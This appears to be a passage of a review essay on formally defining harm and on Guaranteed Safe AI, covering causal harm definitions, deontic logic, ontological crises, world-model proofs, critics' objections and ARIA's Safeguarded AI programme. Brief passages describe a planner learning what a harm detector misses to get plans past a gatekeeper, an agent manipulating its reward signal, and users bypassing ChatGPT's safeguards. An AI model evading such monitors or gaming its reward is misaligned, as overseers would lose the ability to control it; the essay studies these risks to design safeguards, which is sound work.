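To use this in decisions, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times an action's expected harm from its expected utility, the average value of U for that action. λ sets how much extra weight harm gets. They also prove that no objective based only on actions and outcomes can replace the comparison. Under mild conditions, for any such objective there is some change in the environment after which an agent with that objective does needless harm, even if developers retrain it.

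*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a default level of well-being. An action harms a person if she ends up below that level and choosing this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. Its test of causation changes the action but can hold some other facts as they actually were.

This solves one of Bradley's puzzles. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a cannonball that would have killed him anyway hits his body a moment later. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so by the simple comparison it did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Then Batman would have survived without the heart attack, so it did harm him.

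The same step causes a problem in a case that Richens and colleagues gave in reply. An officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. If we hold fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer's decision counts as harm, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. Beckers and colleagues also offer a stricter notion of harm that exempts an action if the alternative would have been worse, but it doesn't help here because the alternative was equally bad.

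Richens and colleagues handle such cases by choosing which causal paths to count. In one of their stories, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which prevents another thief from taking two. In another, she shoots Bob painlessly to spare him death by torture. The two stories have the same causal structure, but Richens and colleagues want to classify only the theft as harmful. They therefore count only the direct effect of Alice's action in the first story and all its effects in the second. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets a modeller choose paths to get the result they want.

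The groups also disagree about the two treatments. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares each treatment with the other and with no treatment, and takes being cured as the default. Under treatment 1, 20 percent of patients die, and treatment 2 would have saved 80 percent of them.

| Treatment | Patients who survive | Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues |
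|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody does no harm. That is true, but Richens and colleagues weigh harm against benefit, and in their calculation giving no treatment comes out better than treatment 2 only if λ is above 3. They also reply that a question about harm has to specify the default. If a doctor had a duty to give treatment 1 and gave nothing, the default should be treatment 1, and the doctor harmed the 30 percent of patients who died but would have lived with it.

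Both definitions are exact once someone has supplied the causal model, the measure of well-being and the default. These choices can decide the verdict, as Beckers and colleagues show with a self-driving car. The car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary vehicle, which is less than the standard 10 seconds for alerting a driver. It steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, less badly than the collision would have. If the model contains only the options "fence" and "do nothing", the car harmed Bob but not in the strict sense. Bob says he would have swerved safely if the car had alerted him. If the modeller adds this option and Bob is right about his driving, the car harmed him in the strict sense too. Beckers and colleagues regard this dependence on the model as a strength because it shows exactly where the disagreement lies. That is useful to a court, but the car can apply the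 definition only if its designers have chosen the options and the default beforehand.

Sometimes the designers also have to choose whose attitude to risk counts. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, driving at 80 percent of the speed limit halves a one-in-a-million risk of death, but the driver slightly dislikes the delay. On their figures, expected harm is lower at the slower speed. Most people still prefer the faster speed, and the definition can match this preference if it treats such small probabilities as zero, which makes the slower speed count as more harmful. Whether a car should copy this preference is a question about values, and the definition can be adapted to either answer.

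The vagueness of the word "harm" also makes it hard to define exactly. Beckers and colleagues suggest a range of normal outcomes that are neither harm nor benefit. If the normal range for a child's birthday present is $15 to $20, however, a present worth $14.99 counts as harming the child.

### Rules about what ought to happen

A car that has hit a cyclist ought to stop and call for help. The rule "always avoid cyclists" can no longer guide it, because the rule is now false and nothing the car does can make it true again. Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, separates what ought to be the case from what is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains how to define the other terms from O p, which means "it ought to be that p". Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory (O ¬p), and permitted if its opposite is not obligatory (¬O ¬p).

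In the standard system, some possible worlds are acceptable, meaning that everyone in them does what they ought to do. O p is true if p holds in all acceptable worlds, and p is permitted if it holds in at least one. There is always at least one acceptable world, so duties never conflict.

In 1963, Roderick Chisholm showed that this system breaks down over duties that arise when someone breaks another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses a version with a promise to help a friend:

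| Statement | Formula |
|---|---|
| You ought to keep your promise | O k |
| It ought to be that if you keep it, you don't apologise | O(k → ¬a) |
| If you don't keep it, you ought to apologise | ¬k → O a |
| You don't keep it | ¬k |

All four statements can plainly be true together. But O k and O(k → ¬a) imply O ¬a, so you ought not to apologise. The other two statements imply O a, so you ought to apologise. The system doesn't allow both obligations.

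Dropping the assumption that duties never conflict makes things worse, because in logics of this kind a single conflict makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting the duty to apologise as O(¬k → a) removes the contradiction, but the formula adds nothing because it already follows from O k, the duty to keep the promise. O k also implies "it ought to be that if you break your promise, you burn down your friend's house".

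Other repairs change what "ought" or "if" means. José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish ideal duties from actual ones, so your ideal duty is to keep the promise and not apologise, but your actual duty is to apologise. According to the encyclopedia, their system lets you escape the actual duty to keep a promise just by deciding to break it, while there is still time to keep it. Reading "if" as "if it were the case that" also avoids the contradiction, but implies that you ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it. Daniel Bonevac treats the conditionals as rules with exceptions, so the duty to apologise prevails. But this makes it hard to express that the promise-breaker violated a duty, since a duty that gives way to an exception isn't violated.

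A popular approach treats conditional duty as a basic notion and often interprets it by ranking possible worlds. Among the worlds where you break the promise, the best are those where you apologise. Another approach attaches times to duties, so you have a duty to help until Friday and a duty to apologise after that. This suits software well, because an engineer can add the rule "always, if the car has hit someone, it stops and calls for help" to the rule against hitting anyone, and rank the two in case they conflict. So the paradox is less of an obstacle to writing particular safety rules than to translating moral language into logic sentence by sentence.

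### When the description of the world changes

Even a perfect formula uses terms from some description of the world, and a system that learns may replace that description. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the result an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of which things and states exist. Suppose an agent's goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds to "atom", so the goal would no longer be well defined.

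De Blanc proposes translating the goal with a map from the new states to the old ones. A good map allows each model to predict what the other predicts, both about the effects of actions and about what the agent will observe. A program searches for the map with the smallest mismatch. In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right and can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Then it learns that there are five squares. The best map found gives these values, to which the last column adds a different goal for comparison:

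| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over unchanged because the agent can observe the right end in both models. If the goal were the second square instead, the middle of the new corridor would count as half a success, and the programmers might not agree with that. Harm has nothing like the end wall that can be observed in both models, so translating a rule about harm could change its meaning without anyone noticing.

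De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and becomes impractical for large ones. Finding this map took ten runs from random starting points. An agent could avoid the problem by pursuing a reward signal, since the agent's inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the signal only stands in for what people want, and the agent might manipulate it.

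A smaller version of the problem can arise in ordinary engineering. If an update to a car's perception software splits "pedestrian" into "person walking", "wheelchair user" and "person on a scooter", someone has to decide which of these the old rule covers. People can decide this before they release the update if they know the categories have changed, but they may not know if the network formed the concepts itself.

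### Working with partial definitions

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) concludes that no mathematically defined utility function can capture human values. It argues that evolution produced many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, at different times and for different situations, and that they don't reduce to a single score. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could write such a function down, but a weaker reason to think that none exists, since a function can be as complicated and sensitive to context as needed. The argument also doesn't count against rules that cover only part of a value.

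Law has long combined exact rules with broader standards. England sets a numerical limit for alcohol in a driver's blood, and has a separate offence of dangerous driving for anyone who drives far below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The limit covers most of the clear cases predictably and with little effort, and courts deal with the rest. Lawmakers also use "harm" without settling its meaning. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 references to "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act.

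Medical researchers routinely measure a drug's harms against a control group, although philosophers still dispute the definition of harm. Richens and colleagues applied their definition to a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, fitted to trial data. Compared with the dose that relieves symptoms most, a somewhat lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90 percent and the benefit by only 2 percent. Someone who rejects their definition in the drowning soldier case could still find this result useful.

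A partial definition can also support a guarantee. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) deals with systems that narrow an expert's options to a short list. Here harm means only that an expert who would have been right without the system is wrong with it. Under certain assumptions, developers can estimate or bound the average harm from data and choose settings that keep it below a limit. The definition is precise enough to test, but it leaves out all other harms, such as experts losing their skills.

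A judge can notice that a rule has produced an absurd result and correct it, but a software gate may apply the same bad rule thousands of times before anyone checks. A system can reduce this risk by passing borderline cases to a person, if it can detect them and the decision can wait.

Another approach is to choose a formula that is stricter than the value. If a gap of 1.5 metres is safe on every acceptable reading, a car that always keeps at least that distance never passes dangerously close, and nobody has to decide whether 1.3 metres would be too close. The formula has to imply the value but need not be equivalent to it. Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to prove that AI systems meet safety specifications, could use formulas of this kind. Young goes further and recommends that hardware enforce limits on speed, force and reach, whatever the software does.

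Such caution can cause delays, since a car that must stay 1.5 metres from cyclists may wait behind one for a long time on a narrow street. The rule also needs evidence that 1.5 metres is enough to prevent harm, even beside a lorry in a strong wind. And the approach depends on finding a measurable quantity that can be used to keep the system well away from harm. Distance, speed and force can serve this purpose for physical injury. For a chatbot that advises a patient, the corresponding formula might be "never discuss medication", which would also stop it from warning the patient about a dangerous combination of drugs.

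## Whether a proof closes the gap between symbol and world or moves it

Even a well-chosen safety formula gives no protection until someone proves that the system obeys it. If the system acts in the world, proving that requires mathematical descriptions of both the system and the world. Some researchers want to build such descriptions for the most advanced AI, but others think this only moves the hard part of the problem into the description.

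### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a dangerous AI system, because testers may miss serious failures. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. The paper calls for developers of such systems to supply a quantitative guarantee, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

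The AI system can remain a black box. It proposes an action or a plan, and a component called a gatekeeper lets the proposal through only if the verifier approves it. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the vehicle, the weather and other road users, and the specification would be a ranked set of rules.

The guarantee is only as good as the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

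(1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>

At ten steps a second, an hour's drive takes 36,000 steps. Being 99 percent sure of a safe hour requires an ε of no more than about 3 in 10 million. The proof doesn't supply ε, so developers have to get it by comparing the model with the world.

The proposal also allows learned concepts. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want. Level 3 specifications are handwritten rules about limited properties. At level 4, the rule is still a logical formula, but neural networks connect some of its symbols to the physical world, as a specification network does.

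They warn that a stand-in for a concept such as harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises against the stand-in. Suppose a detector misses one harmful plan in 10,000. If an AI system proposes 10,000 harmful plans and the detector's errors are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through. A capable planner could raise that chance by learning what the detector misses. An error rate measured on ordinary plans is therefore a poor guide to how often the detector will miss harmful plans that a system has selected for passing the check.

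### Models that nobody has yet

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. He expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of a system's behaviour over short periods. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its onboard software, but this did not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50 to 40 percent.

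Dickson considers the most worrying AI threats far harder to model than a landing. One is that someone uses AI to design a dangerous virus and orders its DNA from a synthesis machine. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation are also missing. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map one-millionth of a human brain.

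These figures rule out exact simulation, but a guarantee may not need it. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied to the critics in early 2025 that one could compare each protein of a virus with each protein on the surface of human cells. If none of them lets the virus in, the virus can't infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but that error is on the safe side. Ammann concedes that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities. "Cannot enter a human cell" is a narrower predicate than "cannot harm people", since a sequence could encode a poison or a virus that infects crops.

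Steve Omohundro, another co-author, has a simpler version in mind. A safety board lists the approved sequences, and the machine makes nothing else. This requires no model of the human body, because software can check whether a sequence is on the list. The board has to judge which sequences are safe.

The 2024 paper contains both kinds of goal. Its list of easy early applications includes machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. It also describes an AI system that verifies that the risk of any given sequence being used harmfully is below a set limit. Dickson's argument is strong against the second goal but weak against the first.

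He has another objection that applies to both. A buyer with a valid proof about a DNA machine still has to check that the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden access. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods for tying a proof to a particular system, but agrees that the hardware must also be secure against tampering.

### What moving the problem achieves

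In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks many papers promise too much. He says of the Guaranteed Safe AI design that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world and that the verifier is sound. He would prefer researchers to spend that time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

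The running example supports his description. The proof of the car's safety rule takes a single step, and all the difficulty is in the assumption about the network. If the network misses one pedestrian in a hundred, proving the rule does not reduce that rate.

Moving the gap can still be useful. The assumption concerns a single component, so testers can check it with labelled images. It stays the same when the manufacturer rewrites the controller, and the proof removes the controller's logic as a source of accidents. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how much of the risk came from the controller. On Mars missions, software was a source of risk.

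Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes these beliefs explicit. They add that if no model is accurate enough to support a guarantee, presumably no other method can provide one either. This is a good reply to anyone who offers a rival guarantee, but Hatfield-Dodds doesn't offer one. He is concerned with where to direct limited effort, which a general argument can't settle.

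Their other reply is weaker. They say an AI system is a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. But the system needs to predict only the results of the plan it has chosen, whereas a verifier's model has to be right about every plan the verifier might approve. The system's knowledge may also be in a form nobody can read.

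Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model has far too many weights to verify. This is true, but it doesn't count against a gatekeeper, which checks the proposed action and not the weights. He also argues against using AI only to write verified tools, because such tools couldn't compete with machine learning at many tasks, and a user could turn one into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best action and carrying out the answer. Omohundro would put gatekeepers in front of dangerous equipment so that it doesn't matter who or what proposes an action, but this protects only the equipment that has a gatekeeper.

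### Cautious models and their price

Ammann's main answer to both critics is over-approximation, which means using a model that allows for more than can really happen. If the system is safe in every case the model allows, and the real case is one of them, then the system is safe in reality. Such a model doesn't have to predict the exact temperature, for example, as long as it is correct that the temperature stays below 50 degrees. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people the same way, by having the verifier consider a set of possible behaviours for each person.

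Allowing for a wider range of conditions in the model leaves the car less freedom to act. At 45 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 29 metres. If the model allows any braking rate from 3 to 8, the car has to leave 67 metres. If it also allows for ice, where the rate might drop to 1, the car has to leave about 200 metres, which would make the car useless in a city.

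Caution is much harder to apply to perception. Suppose the model allows the network to miss any pedestrian at any moment. Then someone could be standing in front of the car whenever the network reports a clear road, so only a stationary car is safe. The support-based shield on the taxiway had this problem and blocked almost every run. To let the car move, the designers need a limit on how often the network is wrong, and such limits can fail when conditions change.

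Runtime monitors could detect some of these changes. A monitor compares what the system observes with what the world model predicts and hands control to a simpler backup if they disagree. A guaranteed system still needs a monitor because the guarantee depends on the model. A car can measure that its brakes are gripping less than the model assumed and slow down, but it can't use a camera to detect a pedestrian that the same camera missed. A second sensor may help. If a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both miss the same person only once in a million cases. The benefit is smaller if the same conditions cause both to fail.

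Ammann also describes a design in which the verifier looks only two steps ahead. It checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety after those steps, for example that the car could still stop on the clear stretch of road. These short proofs are easier, but a long drive requires many of them, so the risk that the model is wrong still adds up.

A rough model can be good enough in practice without any guarantee. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber. According to Ammann, three extra springs in the simulation worked well enough for the robot to beat most people. Nobody has certified how far the springs differ from real rubber.

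### What published guarantees assume

Research on physical systems under software control shows which assumptions engineers state when they publish a guarantee. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. They express the role of an assumption as:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

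Here m is the model, x is the data used in the design, and Ĝ is the guarantee the researchers proved about m and x. The real system is w, its environment is e, and u stands for m, x, w and e together. If assumption A is true of u, the real system has property G. Otherwise the proof applies only to the model.

One assumption could receive several labels, and the 637 labels were distributed as follows:

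| Subject of the assumption | Share |
|---|---|
| The model, such as its simplifications and accuracy | 53.8% |
| Outside conditions, such as other agents and faults | 19.0% |
| Physical conditions, such as starting state and timing | 18.7% |
| Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety guarantees were the most common, but a smaller share of their assumptions concerned perception than for guarantees about performance or about whether a solution exists. Assumptions about neural networks were rare for every kind of guarantee, although many of the systems contained a neural network. The few that appeared typically concerned training. One example is a limit on how quickly the network's output can change with its input, which doesn't determine whether the network detects pedestrians.

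Researchers can make assumptions about sensors explicit. In one surveyed paper, the proof holds if no more than a fixed number of measurements go missing in any window of a certain length. An engineer can check this condition against a log.

Li and colleagues labelled the survey's statements by hand, and may have included some assumptions about sensing under their broad label for simplifications. They searched for papers with explicit guarantees, which favours work on models, and those papers may omit assumptions for lack of space. An unstated assumption can also be true. Still, the results suggest that when a proof moves the problem into perception, researchers often don't describe it there. Li and colleagues recommend stating the minimum detection rate that each guarantee needs and testing how the guarantee changes as perception gets worse. Dalrymple and colleagues would agree, since they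 want developers to state every assumption so that regulators can challenge it.

### Cheaper proofs

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of specialised labour. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, had taken 20 person-years. AI has since greatly reduced the labour required. Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, earlier reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many complex proof steps alone but needed an expert to manage the project. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois now says that AI can automate the hardest and slowest parts of the work.

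As evidence, Galois points to AI-assisted systems that have helped solve long-standing problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and translated Fields Medal-winning proofs into a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. These results are in mathematics, but verifying software depends on the same skill of constructing proofs.

Some properties of software are also easy to specify. Memory errors, such as reading data from outside the space reserved for it, are a convenient target because nearly the same specification fits every program. A compression library could meet that specification and still return the wrong file. To rule that out, someone has to define the right file, which is easy for compression and hard for many other tasks.

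Making proofs easier to produce weakens the objection that verification takes too much work, but it doesn't answer the objection that models and specifications may not match the world. Proofs suit AI particularly well because a checker can immediately accept or reject each attempt, whereas someone has to take measurements to find out whether a claim about pedestrians or proteins is true.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted it would soon help much with models. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft models, look for counterexamples and point out gaps, while people review the results. The progress on proofs fits both predictions, so it doesn't show who is right about models.

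### ARIA's turn to software

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme based on these ideas that Dalrymple initially directed. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical settings, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine British teams that were to develop methods for such guarantees.

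The plan has changed a great deal since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the agency stopped a strand that would have trained specialised AI for the work. General models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million for that strand went to software tools for modelling and proof. In 2026, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first round continues. One first-round project deals with pharmaceutical supply chains, and its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before choosing applications.

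The new money is for cybersecurity. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight projects that share £22 million, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. There is good evidence that verification works in this field. In an earlier American military programme, verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

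ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, the growing threat of cyberattacks, quicker feedback from software projects and fading hopes for an international agreement on gatekeepers, and doesn't present it as a concession to the critics. But the world model is also easiest to write for software. The programme ends in late 2027, and with fewer projects on physical systems, it will provide less evidence on the claim that the critics dispute most.

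The programme and its critics have moved closer together on one point. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's 2026 thesis, Ammann writes that as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Hatfield-Dodds had made much the same observation as a criticism, but Ammann treats it as a reason to build better tools for people to examine those assumptions.

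### How accurate a model has to be

The disagreement is narrower than the titles of the talks and papers suggest. Ammann doesn't think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open, or problems that depend on what particular people do. She recommends it for well-understood domains such as electricity grids. Dickson expects formal methods to go on making cars and drones safer, but not to guarantee that they never crash. How much the two sides disagree depends on the task:

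| Task | What the world model has to describe | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A library makes no memory errors | The programming language and the processor | Very little |
| A DNA machine makes only approved sequences | The list and the machine | Whether the real machine matches the proof |
| A controller keeps a power grid stable | Equipment, power flows and demand | Whether a cautious model leaves enough freedom |
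| A car stops for pedestrians | Braking, movement and the network's misses | Whether measured miss rates hold in use |
| A DNA machine makes nothing harmful | Human biology and possible misuse | Whether a usable model is anywhere near |
| A chatbot never harms its users | What people believe and do after reading | Very little, since neither side expects a proof soon |

Much of the remaining dispute is about attackers. Dickson argues that a guarantee well below 100 percent is of little interest for a DNA machine. If each attempt to make a pathogen has a 1 percent chance of success, someone who can make 300 independent attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A modest bound on the probability of failure could be valuable for a power grid that has to cope with the weather, because the weather isn't chosen to exploit the model's mistakes.

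Dickson also suspects that a model good enough for a 50 percent guarantee would need nearly as much detail as one good enough for certainty. Ammann thinks a model can leave out most of the detail if its assumptions are cautious. Both can be right about different tasks. Engineers know the governing equations for a grid and can add a margin to each quantity, but they may not know which quantities need a margin for a virus. An experiment could test whether a cautious model is enough for a particular task by building one, counting how many useful actions the gatekeeper still allows, and checking whether the system fails more often than the proven bound.
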